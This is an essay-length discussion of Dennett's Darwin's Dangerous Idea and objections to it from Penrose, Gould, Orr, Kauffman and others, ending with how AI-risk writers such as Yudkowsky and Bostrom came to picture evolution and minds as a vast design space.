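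Chomsky thinks that much of language is innate, which raises the question of how it evolved. In 1972 he wrote that it was perfectly safe to attribute this to natural selection, so long as one realised that the claim had no substance and meant only that some natural explanation existed. In 1988 he suggested that a mutation might have made it possible to build endlessly many sentences, for reasons to do with the physics of cells or of complex brains. He had a point about the lack of substance, because a plausible story about why grammar would have been useful doesn't show how it arose.

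Pinker and Bloom (1990) argued that language is like other complex abilities, such as echolocation, and that only natural selection can explain such abilities. Stephen Jay Gould preferred to think that human brains had grown large for other reasons and that language was a side effect. Dennett replied that even if language began this way, selection could still have shaped it, since organs often start with one use and then evolve to suit another.

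Chomsky said something similar in a February 1996 letter to The New York Review of Books. He complained that the biologist John Maynard Smith had misread him, and said that the difficulty of imagining how language or wings evolved might disappear once biologists knew more about what was physically possible. Maynard Smith was delighted that they agreed, but didn't think Chomsky's earlier words could easily be read that way. The quarrel continued, and in a later exchange in the same magazine, Ian Tattersall said that discussion of the origins of language had become polarized.

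In 1972 Chomsky wondered whether a creature with our physical characteristics could have had any other kind of grammar. If it couldn't, our grammar was what Dennett calls a forced move. Chomsky thought this would make talk of evolution irrelevant, but Dennett thought that laws of form could affect organisms only through some process of selection.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's argument is more ambitious than the others because it relies on a mathematical proof. Kurt Gödel proved his theorem in 1931 by constructing, for each consistent system of axioms for arithmetic, a sentence that means, in effect, that the system can't prove it. If the system proved this sentence, it would have proved something false. So a system that proves only truths can't prove the sentence, and the sentence is therefore true. Alan Turing's work extended the result to computer programs.

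Penrose's argument, from *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and his replies to its critics, goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician recognises truths of arithmetic by running some program, P.
2. Mathematical reasoning breaks down into steps that anyone can see are correct, so the mathematician can tell that P never proves anything false.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence, G, that P can't prove.
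4. The mathematician, knowing that P proves only truths, can see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician recognises a truth that P can't prove, which contradicts the first step.
6. This works for any program, so mathematicians don't recognise truths by running one.

Dennett mainly challenges the second step (pp. 436–443), because a program can be good at mathematics without being infallible. If P sometimes endorses falsehoods, Gödel's theorem doesn't show that P must miss any particular truth. If P never endorses falsehoods but is too complicated for anyone to check, the mathematician can't know that it is reliable, and the fourth step fails.

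Penrose had considered both possibilities. He thought it far-fetched that a "horrendously complicated" program could produce reasoning made of simple and obvious steps, and he thought mathematicians were too rigorous to be using an unreliable one. Dennett replied that a program with no access to its own workings would also have to report that its answers came to it by intuition. Mathematicians achieve rigour largely by working together, making mistakes in public and counting on others to correct them.

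At a workshop in northern Sweden in 1993, the physicist Hans Hansson said he would advise any government against paying for a perpetual-motion machine, and asked Penrose whether he would advise against paying for a machine that detects mathematical truths. Penrose said the machine would be worth the money if the questions "just somehow bubble up out of the ground", but that an intelligent opponent who could examine its program could devise a question to defeat it. Dennett answered that an opponent with enough information about mathematicians' brains could presumably do the same to them.

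Most logicians reject the argument too. *Orchestrated objective reduction*, an article on Penrose's theory of consciousness, quotes the philosopher John Burgess as saying that they seem to agree it is fallacious but don't all agree on where the fallacy is. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found a second, more interesting argument in Penrose's next book, *Shadows of the Mind*, which most critics had ignored. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examined this second argument in a formal system that can prove Gödel's more cautious claim that either no machine can match the mind or some mathematical questions are absolutely undecidable. That claim leaves open the possibility that minds are machines.

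### What the AI proofs of 2026 settle

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list some of the mathematics that AI produced in 2026. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, and in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced" him near the end. McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that the proof is 17 million lines long and that no human has read it through. It is written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified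 it the next day with several proof-checkers.

These results refute the popular version of Penrose's argument, that major mathematical discoveries require an insight no program can match. A review of *Shadows of the Mind* in Plus Maths said he believed that a computer could never discover some things that are obvious to a mathematician. It is now easier to find examples of programs discovering things that mathematicians had missed than examples of what he described.

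The results also make Penrose's dismissal of the two possibilities look much weaker. Claude is an extremely complicated program that nobody fully understands, and it makes mistakes, but it could still find a proof. Separate programs provided the rigour by checking every step. This is close to Dennett's picture of fallible mathematicians whose colleagues correct them.

But the results don't refute the more careful version of the argument. Lean's checkers accept only what follows from its axioms, so the Riemann hypothesis is not one of the truths that those axioms leave unprovable. By 1995 Penrose had also conceded that fallible programs could be very good at finding mathematical truths. He could say that the Riemann hypothesis arose naturally, since nobody devised it to defeat Claude. Claude's success also doesn't show that human brains run programs, because brains might do mathematics in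 a different way.

The proofs also don't settle whether Claude understands mathematics. Searle could say that Claude is in the same position as his person answering questions in Chinese. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs haven't done so. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want, but the theorem is proved even if the proof gives no one insight. People's failure to understand the proof is also little evidence of whether Claude does. Its length may not be much evidence either, since Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge thinks most of it is probably unnecessary.

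### Whether all four believe in skyhooks

Dennett portrays all four men as looking for skyhooks or trying to protect the mind from Darwin. But by his definition, a skyhook is a mind-first power that did not come from mindless processes. Gödel does seem to have believed in one, since he thought that the brain had not come about "in the Darwinian manner" and that a life force was a basic element of the universe.

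Searle thought that consciousness was as biological as digestion and that neurons caused it, and Dennett acknowledges that Searle accepted that it evolved. Dennett still calls Searle's position "a pure expression of the belief in skyhooks", because Dennett assumes that if mindless processes can build something, then some program can do what it does. One can doubt this assumption without doubting evolution, since stomachs also evolved and running a program cannot digest food.

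Fodor described himself as a "fully signed up atheist" and accused his opponents of bringing back a designer whenever they wrote about what Mother Nature wanted. HuffPost quotes him as saying in 2008 that, in his more bitter moods, he thought the trouble with Darwin was that Darwin believed in intelligent design. If Sober's pebbles are a good analogy, Fodor underestimated what a mindless process could do, but he didn't propose a mind to do it instead. Chomsky appealed to physics, which is also mindless. Dennett may be right that Chomsky left the origin of language a mystery, but Chomsky didn't invoke a skyhook by leaving it unexplained.

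Penrose comes closest to making this objection. He proposed that the brain uses effects that no program could reproduce and that a future theory of quantum gravity would describe. Dennett says on page 446 that Penrose had no reason from physics to expect this, and expected it only because AI would otherwise be possible. If such effects exist and natural selection used them, the resulting brain could be a crane. But Penrose also speculated that the final theory of physics might involve something like creativity, and he suspected that living things organise themselves better than blind selection should allow. After a week with him in Sweden, Dennett concluded that Penrose was definitely looking for a skyhook but would probably settle for a new crane.

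## The objection that living things are not engineered and their possibilities cannot be listed

Stephen Jay Gould (1997), in *Darwinian Fundamentalism*, complained that Dennett recognised only one basic crane, natural selection, and treated everything else as either an attachment to it or a skyhook. Gould proposed "an assortment of basic cranes" instead. Natural selection might be the biggest, but chance, the way embryos develop and the way species branch also contributed to evolution.

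The case for chance came from the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura, who argued that most changes in the letters of DNA make no difference to the organism and spread by luck. Suppose each copy of a gene mutates at a rate of μ per generation. A population of N animals has 2N copies of the gene, so it produces 2Nμ new mutations in each generation. If none of them matters, every copy has the same chance, 1/(2N), of being the one from which all later copies descend. Neutral changes therefore take over the population at a rate of

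2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

The size of the population cancels out, and selection plays no part in the calculation.

Studies of embryos provided more evidence. Flies and vertebrates use the same family of genes to lay out their bodies, and squids, flies and vertebrates all rely on the same gene to develop eyes, although these groups have evolved separately for at least 500 million years. Gould concluded that development limits what selection can do. The shared eye gene also weakens one of Dennett's examples. He treats the repeated evolution of eyes as a sign that vision is often the best move available, but lineages that inherited the same gene did not evolve eyes entirely independently.

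Selection also can't explain why a meteor hit the Earth 65 million years ago. Gould suggests that mammals may have survived the impact because they were small, and may have been small because they couldn't compete with large dinosaurs.

Yet Gould also wrote that he knew of no mechanism except natural selection with the proven power to build things that work as well as eyes do. H. Allen Orr, an evolutionary geneticist whose review of the book Gould quotes, said that biologists were almost unanimous about this. Orr complained that many of the features they try to explain as adaptations show no obvious signs of design. So both men dispute how much of the history of life consists of lifting, but not Dennett's account of lifting itself. Drift may even help with lifting by carrying a lineage to a genome that is only one letter away from some improvement, though Dennett couldn't call drift a crane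 because natural selection didn't produce it.

Dennett had invited the attack by writing, in italics, that the algorithmic level best accounts for the speed of the antelope, the wing of the eagle, the diversity of species and every other "occasion for wonder" in nature. Gould accepted this for the antelope and the eagle, but he asked why there are more than 500,000 species of beetle and fewer than 50 of priapulids, a group of worms, and whether anybody could believe that the difference simply follows from natural selection.

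In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett said that Gould had misquoted him on a related point. He had claimed that adaptationist thinking, not adaptation, has a role in the analysis of every biological event, and he had often allowed that comets and other catastrophes might be the main cause of particular events. The distinction is valid, since a biologist has to ask whether a feature is useful even to find out that it isn't. But it doesn't justify the remark about the diversity of species. Gould correctly complained that the letter had not answered his arguments about cranes and algorithms.

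### Orr on speed and inheritance

Orr reviewed the book twice in 1996, first in the journal *Evolution* and then in the *Boston Review*, and criticised Dennett for never mentioning Kimura. Dennett (1996) replied in *One Fan's Pratfalls* that Kimura's theory is about the spelling of genomes, whereas his own subject was design.

Dennett and Orr also quarrelled about Dennett's claim that genomes could have drifted apart faster than they actually evolved. Orr said that population genetics proves no such thing. Dennett partly conceded, saying he had meant the speed at which a genome moves away from its starting point, not the speed at which it arrives at something useful. Orr answered in print that Dennett seemed to have "no idea what he's talking about". Dennett's *Open Letter to H. Allen Orr* (2007) says that Orr later accepted the point in a private letter but never publicly withdrew the criticism.

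A standard calculation suggests that both had a point. A new mutation that gives its carriers a small advantage, s, has a chance of about 2s of taking over the population. Helpful mutations therefore take over at a rate of

2Nμ × 2s = 4Nsμ

where μ is now the rate at which helpful mutations arise. With 10,000 animals and an advantage of 1%, that is 400μ, or 400 times the rate for neutral mutations that arise equally often. So selection can easily outrun drift where helpful mutations are common. Dennett's claim is true of most genomes most of the time because such mutations are very rare and selection removes the harmful ones. That is a fact about genomes rather than a theorem.

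Orr's other technical objection was to Dennett's claim that natural selection would work in any material. Before biologists accepted Mendel's work on heredity, many of them thought that parents' traits blended in their offspring like paints. Under blending, an animal with a 16% advantage that mated with ordinary animals would have offspring with an 8% advantage, then 4%, then 2%, and evolution would soon stall. Orr concluded that the material does matter. Dennett replied that the code is what matters here, and on this point he was clearly right. Blending would stall evolution in a computer program too, and Mendel's rules would work just as well there. Mendel didn't know what genes were made of, and neither did Ronald Fisher, who reconciled Mendel's rules with Darwin's theory in 1930.

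### Spandrels and a rocket

In a 1979 paper, Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known case against seeing design everywhere. Their example was the Basilica di San Marco in Venice, where domes rest on arches and mosaics cover the tapering triangular surfaces between the arches. Gould and Lewontin called these surfaces spandrels and argued that they are an unavoidable result of putting a dome on round arches, though a visitor might suppose that the builders made them to hold the mosaics. They argued that many features of animals are by-products of the same sort.

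Dennett thought the spandrels were a bad example. Builders have to put something between the arches and the dome, but they can choose its shape, and the shape at San Marco is a good choice. He originally thought its advantages were only aesthetic. The engineer Robert Mark then showed that it also helps to support the dome, which made the spandrels look even more like adaptations. This doesn't show that animals have no by-products. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry of the compound that carries oxygen, and it would carry oxygen just as well if nobody could see its color.

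John Maynard Smith, who had organised the symposium for which Gould and Lewontin wrote their paper, reviewed Dennett's book favourably in the New York Review of Books. In the review he said that the paper had done biologists good. After it, biologists had to find better evidence for stories such as the proposal that flamingos are pink because the colour hides them against the sunset.

But Maynard Smith agreed with Dennett that biologists can't avoid asking what things are for. He had designed aircraft during the Second World War, and in 1945 he spent two days studying captured German weapons. As he remembered it, the V2 rocket had a gyroscope connected to its fuel supply, where one would expect it to be connected to the steering. An engineer who saw this would assume that it had a purpose. Maynard Smith left readers to work out what it was, but the likely answer is that a ballistic rocket's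 range depends on its speed when the engine stops, so an instrument that measured the speed had to be able to cut off the fuel. A few years later he was asking the same sort of question about the teeth of mammals, and the fact that nobody had designed them made no difference to his thinking. He came to believe that astronauts who found a creature with eyes and legs on Mars could not tell by examining it whether it had evolved or was a robot.

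This is good evidence for Dennett's method, because it comes from someone who had used it successfully in both fields. It is strongest for things like teeth and gyroscopes, which are obviously for something, but it doesn't help much with the unpromising features that worried Orr.

### What "biology is engineering" commits Dennett to

Dennett made this way of working a principle. He writes in the summary of his eighth chapter that biology "is not just like engineering; it is engineering", and on page 187 he calls the engineering perspective obligatory for all Darwinian thinking.

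The philosopher Tim Lewens examined the comparison in his book *Organisms and Artifacts* (2004). He thinks it helps to show why biologists still talk about purposes when they no longer believe in a designer, and that it can help them explain the forms of living things. He also warns about the pitfalls of design thinking and discusses whether explanations by selection conflict with explanations by development. Engineers usually start with a problem and look for a solution, so one pitfall is to assume that each part of an animal solves a problem that was there beforehand. Some problems arise only from what the animals themselves do, as when beavers have to repair the dams that beavers build.

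Dennett's principle is weaker than it seems, because it means only that we can ask why any feature is the way it is, and the answer may be that there is no reason. The chemist Manfred Eigen thought there was a good reason why DNA has four letters rather than two. But many of life's molecules could have been mirror images of what they are, and it was probably an accident that life began using one form rather than the other, which selection then made permanent.

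Engineers preserve accidents too. Dennett repeats a story he heard from the computer designer Danny Hillis about engineers whose prototype for a military device had a sagging circuit board. They propped the board up with a brass doorknob from the laboratory. When one of them later inspected the manufactured units, he found a precisely milled copy of the doorknob in every one.

Dennett thought that natural selection's lack of foresight makes its products unlike an engineer's. Engineers worry about side effects they can't foresee, so they usually give each part one job and insulate it from the others. Natural selection produces huge numbers of poorly insulated designs, most of which fail, but occasionally a side effect proves useful. Parts of organisms therefore often do several jobs, and someone who took a cell apart expecting each part to have one function would misunderstand it. Dennett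 knew of a few artifacts with parts like this, including a tiny printer that stored its batteries inside its roller, but he thought people found them delightful because they were rare.

Another mistake is to study only the finished product. The ribs in the vaults of Gothic cathedrals look ornamental, but they stiffened the wooden scaffolding while the masons filled in the spaces between them. An organism is more constrained than a building, because it has to stay alive at every stage of its growth. This can rule out some designs that seem reasonable. An animal that could grow tusks of 20 or 40 centimetres might be unable to grow 30-centimetre ones, if no genetic change produced that length. The mathematician James Murray's models of how animals get their markings easily produce a spotted animal with a striped tail, but not a striped one with a spotted tail. Dennett warns that such results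 do not prove a design impossible. People who have only seen ships in bottles might think a whole pear could not be put in one, until they learn that growers hang the bottle on the tree and the pear grows inside it.

Dennett concludes that biologists who ignore development have been careless engineers, not that they have taken engineering too seriously. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the comparison requires organisms to be tidy, but it makes his principle much weaker. Gould and Orr wanted to know how much of an organism selection designed, and calling biology engineering doesn't answer that if engineering includes accidents, side effects and leftovers from construction.

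### Kauffman's change of mind about laws

Stuart Kauffman, a biologist then associated with the Santa Fe Institute, wanted to show that selection was not the only source of order. In his computer simulations, populations settled into patterns that selection couldn't remove. He used this idea to explain why the early embryos of fish, frogs, chickens and people look so similar. He thought opportunities to improve the early stages of development had run out sooner than those to improve the later stages.

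Dennett accepted most of this but described it differently (pp. 220–228). The foundations of churches vary less than their steeples because there are fewer good ways to build a foundation. He thought Kauffman had found rules that any process of design must follow, and called the study of such rules "meta-engineering".

Such rules also complicate the search for signs of copying, because a detail that looks arbitrary may not be. Dennett imagines two rival firms whose plastic hammer handles have the same intricate coloured whorls. That would look like theft, unless firms have to stir the plastic as it sets to make a handle strong, and stirring always leaves those whorls.

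Dennett objected when Kauffman called his principles laws. He gave the example of car keys, which were almost always needed to start a car in 1995. He said this was a regularity that reflected the risk of theft and the price of locks, not a law of nature. Many cars now start with a button, which tends to support his view.

Kauffman later went much further in *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* (2012), where he, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo and the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil argue that no law could determine how life evolves. To predict how the planets move, a physicist first chooses the quantities that matter, such as positions and momenta. These define a space of every state the planets could be in, and the laws of motion determine their path through it. Longo and his colleagues think biologists can't take that first step, because the quantities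 that matter in evolution include functions, and new functions keep appearing.

One of their examples is the swim bladder, an organ partly filled with gas that lets a fish control its depth. They think it evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Nobody who saw those lungs could have listed depth control among the functions evolution would produce. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium might evolve to live only inside them. The bladder wouldn't cause the organism to evolve, but it would make its way of life possible, which the three call "enablement". Selection never favoured swim bladders for housing worms, so evolution creates new opportunities without selecting for them.

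### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman often makes the same point with a screwdriver, whose uses he says cannot be completely listed. It can turn screws, open paint tins, wedge a door, scrape putty or stab someone. Tied to a pole, it can spear fish, and its owner could rent the pole to a neighbour for a share of the catch.

It is hard to see how anyone could list every use of a screwdriver. Each use depends on something else, such as a tin, a door or a custom of renting tools, and new things like these keep appearing. Nobody could have listed opening paint tins before there were paint tins. The uses also have no natural order, so nobody can work out the next one from those already listed. Someone who knows that a screwdriver opens tins can't infer from this that it will hold a door. Kauffman concludes that no algorithm could generate all the uses.

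Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman applied this to AI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They use the psychologists' term "affordance" for an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to a creature with goals. Even a bacterium uses one when it swims towards sugar. They argue that an algorithm can work only with the categories it has been given, or with combinations of them, so it can't recognise an affordance that falls outside them. They conclude that AI built from algorithms will not achieve general intelligence.

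Jaeger, an evolutionary biologist and philosopher, extended the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024). The paper argues that organisms have goals of their own because they continually make and repair themselves, while an algorithm's target comes from outside. An organism's body and its information processing are inseparable, while engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can. Organisms also live in a "large world", where most problems are not clearly defined and they must first work out what is relevant, whereas algorithms operate in "small worlds", where somebody has already defined the problem. *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), by Jaeger and several colleagues, argues that no algorithm could work out what is relevant, because it would need a defined problem before it could start.

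If Jaeger is right, Samuel's checkers program isn't a step on Dennett's gradual path from bacteria to minds, because checkers is a very small world. A computer-checked proof is also a small world, so the AI proofs of 2026 don't refute him.

### Whether a list of genomes is a list of functions

Dennett's idea that biological possibility depends on the starting point partly answers the objection, because it doesn't require a list of functions. On page 119 he points out that five billion years ago tigers were at best a very remote possibility. Complex cells had to exist first, and then plants that filled the air with oxygen. He prefers to say that some things are "more possible" than others, and he would like to rank ten-pound tomatoes, aquatic dogs, flying horses and flying trees by how hard they are to reach. He also calls viability a moving target, because a creature's environment consists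 largely of other creatures. These ideas are very close to enablement.

Dennett, by contrast, assumes a fixed library of possibilities. He can do this for genomes because a short program could in principle print every sequence of a given length.

The program, though, prints a list of spellings. Dennett himself says that a sequence specifies nothing without a cell to read it, just as the score of Beethoven's Fifth would be no use to Martians who had never seen a violin. A gene's effect also depends on its surroundings. Dennett quotes Dawkins's example of a gene that damages the brain in a way that prevents reading. It would be a gene for dyslexia in a society with schools, but in prehistoric times it might have had no noticeable effect, or it might have stopped people from reading animal tracks. The sequence would occupy the same place in the library in both cases.

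A complete list could pair every genome with every possible environment, described atom by atom. The list would be finite if physics allows only finitely many arrangements, although nobody could ever write it. But it still wouldn't show what anything was for. Dennett explains why on page 102, using an imaginary joke calculator that usually gives wrong answers. Someone could trace every electron in it and in an ordinary calculator, and understand each step perfectly, without noticing that only one of them gets its sums right.

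The same difficulty applies to programs. Because Dennett's laptop has limited memory, one could in principle run every program in the Library of Toshiba until it stopped or began to repeat itself. That would show everything the programs do to the laptop, but not everything people could use them for. Dennett mentions on page 232 that an obsolete DEC-10, a large computer of the 1960s and 1970s, makes a good anchor for a boat mooring. No list of programs would include that use, because it depends on the computer's weight.

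Longo and his colleagues are right that a list of all genomes or programs is not a list of all functions. This counts against seeing Design Space as a map with the value of every design already marked on it. It also adds to the difficulty of measuring design, since those measures require someone to choose a function first. But it doesn't show that a mindless process can't find new functions. Natural selection produced the swim bladder without a list of functions. It was enough that a lung happened to help a fish control its depth and that the fish left more offspring as a result.

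The argument about AI has the same gap. If a program simulates steel, wood and friction accurately enough, a simulated screwdriver can wedge a simulated door, even though nobody programmed it as a doorstop. A search that tried objects at random and kept whatever held the door would discover this use. Language models also suggest uses for screwdrivers that no programmer specified. Jaeger could reply that the models are recombining what people have written, and that in the simulation a person decided that the door should stay open.

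That reply is stronger than the argument about lists, because it concerns who sets the goal. It resembles Terrence Deacon's complaint that a chess program gets its power from a wall socket and has nothing to lose. Today's programs mostly fit that description, but it would not fit Dennett's robot, which has to find its own energy for four centuries and decide which of its neighbours to trust. Jaeger would have to say either that no such robot is possible or that whatever controlled it would no longer be an algorithm. The fact that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver doesn't establish either claim.

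## What AI risk writers took from this picture

Many people who warn about advanced AI describe evolution as a mindless search through a vast space of designs, and they expect engineers to reach parts of that space that evolution never could. This closely resembles Dennett's picture, though there is little direct evidence that they learned it from him. Some of them read Dennett and said so, but they credit him with other ideas, and they could have learned this one from several other authors.

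The two writers who matter most here are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist, has written since about 2000 on what machines smarter than people might do. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk has taken place. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, brought the subject to a wider audience with *Superintelligence* (2014).

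### Looking for signs of copying

To detect copying, Dennett advises looking for odd details and ignoring features that anyone would have hit upon. "Crane" and "skyhook" would be excellent evidence of borrowing from him, because hardly anyone would choose that pair of words independently. A space of possible designs is much weaker evidence, because "design space" is an ordinary engineering term for the range of designs available.

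Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) explains the human mind as a product of natural selection and then considers how an artificial one might differ. Its long bibliography includes Richard Dawkins's *Climbing Mount Improbable* and books by Douglas Hofstadter and Terrence Deacon, whom Dennett also drew on, but nothing by Dennett. The paper takes its account of evolution from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, and quotes their remark that studying organisms is more like reverse engineering than like physics. A reader who knew only Dennett's work would probably have attributed that comparison to him.

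One detail in the paper looks like a trace of the quarrel between Dennett and Gould. Yudkowsky warns AI designers against leaving out parts of the human mind that seem useless, because features that look like accidents often turn out to have a function. He adds that the spandrels of San Marco "are still holding the roof up". Robert Mark made the same point against Gould and Lewontin, but Yudkowsky cites only Gould and Lewontin's paper. He might have read the point in Dennett or Mark, or thought of the joke himself.

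His later essays give no clearer evidence of Dennett's influence. *An Alien God* (2007) starts from Paley's watch, as Dennett's argument does, but relies on the biologist George Williams. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (June 2008) never mentions Dennett, although its title suggests a connection more strongly than any of the others.

The evidence that people in this circle read Dennett is better for other subjects. LessWrong's notice of his death, *Daniel Dennett has died* (2024), says that he had a big influence on the site and credits him with the terms "belief in belief", "the intentional stance" and "intuition pump". Belief in belief is thinking you ought to believe something and mistaking this for believing it. Yudkowsky had used the term, with credit to Dennett, in 2007. The intentional stance is the practice of predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs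 and desires. An intuition pump is a thought experiment meant to bring out an intuition. One contributor to the page writes that Dennett shaped their thinking about how minds could exist in a world made of atoms, and another remembers a talk of his about memes, but nobody there mentions Design Space.

Yudkowsky came close to answering the question himself in 2011, when he wrote in a comment that he had seen his way of explaining philosophical puzzles in only one other author, apart from "rumors that it's in Dennett books I haven't read". He was replying to *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who soon afterwards became head of Yudkowsky's research institute. Muehlhauser argued that Less Wrong's views belonged to a tradition founded by the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine, although the site's members had reached them without much contact with that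 tradition. Dennett belongs to it too, and he dedicated *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* to Quine as his teacher and friend.

So as of 2011, Yudkowsky had not read some of Dennett's books, though he didn't say which. He also said he had invented his positions as he needed them and only afterwards looked for the nearest philosopher, but he was talking about ethics, so we can't infer from this where he got his picture of evolution. Another reader of the post pointed out that philosophical ideas spread into the wider culture, and people absorb them without knowing their source. That may well have happened here, but it would have left no record.

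### Other places the idea could have come from

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* in 1984, eleven years before Dennett's book. Sloman wanted researchers to map the many differences among possible minds and stop looking for a single line between things with minds and things without. Dennett would also have rejected a single line, but Sloman expected many sharp breaks between possible minds, whereas Dennett preferred to fill such gaps with intermediate cases.

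In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, starts from Sloman's paper and treats every mind as a piece of software. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, so one could list all possible minds in order of length, and the list would never end. This closely resembles Dennett's Library of Toshiba, except that Dennett stopped at eight million digits, but anyone who thinks of minds as programs could reach the same idea without Dennett.

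The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge is another likely source. In his 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", which Yudkowsky's 2002 paper cites, Vinge wrote that natural selection has to use the world as its own simulator, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to make this inner testing faster still. His argument is close to Dennett's account of Popperian creatures, which appeared two years later.

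Dennett and Yudkowsky also had some sources in common, which could explain the resemblance between them. Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) contains both Paley's watch and a space of possible animals that evolution explores in small steps, and Dennett used both. Dennett probably did influence these writers, but mostly on belief and the mind. They probably learned to think of evolution as a designer from Dawkins, Williams, and Tooby and Cosmides.

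### Optimization processes

Yudkowsky uses his own term, "optimization process", for both evolution and engineers. He explains it in *Optimization and the Singularity*, an essay of 23 June 2008, with the example of a car. If someone jumbled up the car's parts, or its atoms, you almost certainly couldn't travel in the result. A car is therefore an extremely improbable object, judged by what a traveller wants. An optimization process is anything that reliably produces such improbable things, by hitting very small targets in a very large space of possibilities.

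Yudkowsky later proposed to measure "optimization power" with the same formula as functional information, except that F becomes the fraction of all possible outcomes at least as good as the one the process achieved. The measure has the same weakness, because somebody has to rank the outcomes. For a human designer, the ranking comes from what the designer wants, and for natural selection Yudkowsky uses success at replication. He admits that treating either as having consistent preferences is only an approximation.

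But he also suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used, which functional information doesn't take into account. If a hundred coins must all show heads, someone who keeps each head achieves about half a bit per toss, while someone who starts again after every tail achieves around 4 × 10^−29 bits. Dennett needed a measure of design work, and this ratio at least separates how good a result is from how much work it took. It doesn't help Dennett compare a shark with a car, since nobody can count the possible outcomes for either.

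By this standard, evolution is remarkably stupid. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, another essay from 2007, Yudkowsky uses textbook results from population genetics to show how slow it is. Even when a mutation with an advantage of s does take over a population of N organisms, it takes on average about

2 ln(N) ÷ s

generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, that is about 768 generations. For animals that breed as slowly as people, that is around 19,000 years for a single change. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky says that a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

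Designers differ from evolution in more than speed. In *An Alien God* his example is the human retina, which is built backwards, with the nerves in front of the light-sensitive cells. Turning it round would require many changes at once, and an animal with only some of them would be blind. An engineer can make all the changes together, or accept a useless intermediate stage on the way to a working design. In his 2002 paper he had already concluded that AI designers can jump across gaps in the space that evolution has to go around.

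Dennett says much the same about foresight, but he wants to show that excellent design needs no mind behind it. Yudkowsky assumes that his readers accept this and wants them to see how strange evolution is as a designer. Foxes seem designed to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape foxes. A single engineer would not plan both, just as nobody would build a toaster with one part that sends electricity to the coils and another that blocks it. An elephant whose last teeth have worn out starves slowly. A painless death would not make its genes any less common, but nothing in evolution favours one. Yudkowsky therefore takes evolution as proof that something can be very good at design and completely indifferent to everything people care about.

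In *Evolution as God?* (2007), a blogger who quoted the essay that November asked where the matter and the laws of physics that evolution needs came from. That is a fair question for a theory of everything, but Yudkowsky's claim, like Dennett's, is only about how design can arise once those laws exist.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay comes closest to the idea of cranes. Most products of evolution, such as cats, do nothing to improve evolution itself, but Yudkowsky names sex, cells and DNA as rare exceptions that made later evolution work better. Sex is also one of Dennett's three examples of a crane. Yudkowsky doesn't use the word "crane", and he is mainly interested in what would happen if an AI could redesign the whole process that designs it. He and the economist Robin Hanson debated that question later that year.

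### A small dot in a large space

*The Design Space of Minds-in-General* describes a diagram in which all human minds fit in a tiny dot. A region around the dot contains minds that are smarter than ours but still recognisably people, and a region around that contains whatever such people might grow into. The rest of the diagram contains every other possible mind. Natural selection isn't a mind, so Yudkowsky places it outside the space of minds, at the bottom of a still larger space of optimization processes.

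The human dot is small because of the way sexual species evolve. The 2002 paper explains this with an imaginary eye that needs five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene were present in only 20% of the population, and independently of the others, then the proportion of people born with a complete eye would be

0.2^5 = 1 in 3,125

An eye like that would give the genes that build it almost no advantage. A complicated organ can evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all of its parts, and this applies to brains too. People differ in small ways that seem large to them because they spend their lives comparing themselves with each other. Bostrom makes the same point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by describing the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours in the space of possible minds.

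Artificial minds need not share any such inheritance. Yudkowsky points out that people and petunias share a molecular machine, ATP synthase, that has hardly changed in two billion years. He says that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia do, so he thinks it is a trick question to ask what "AIs" will want. According to LessWrong's *Mind design space*, we can safely assume that a stranger has emotions, senses and a language, but we can't assume the same of an AI, because these traits result from the conditions our ancestors lived in and an AI would have a different history.

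He supports the warning with a calculation. A trillion bits can specify 2 to the power of a trillion minds, a number with about 300 billion digits. Each of these minds is another chance for the claim "all of these minds do X" to be false and for the claim "at least one of these minds does X" to be true.

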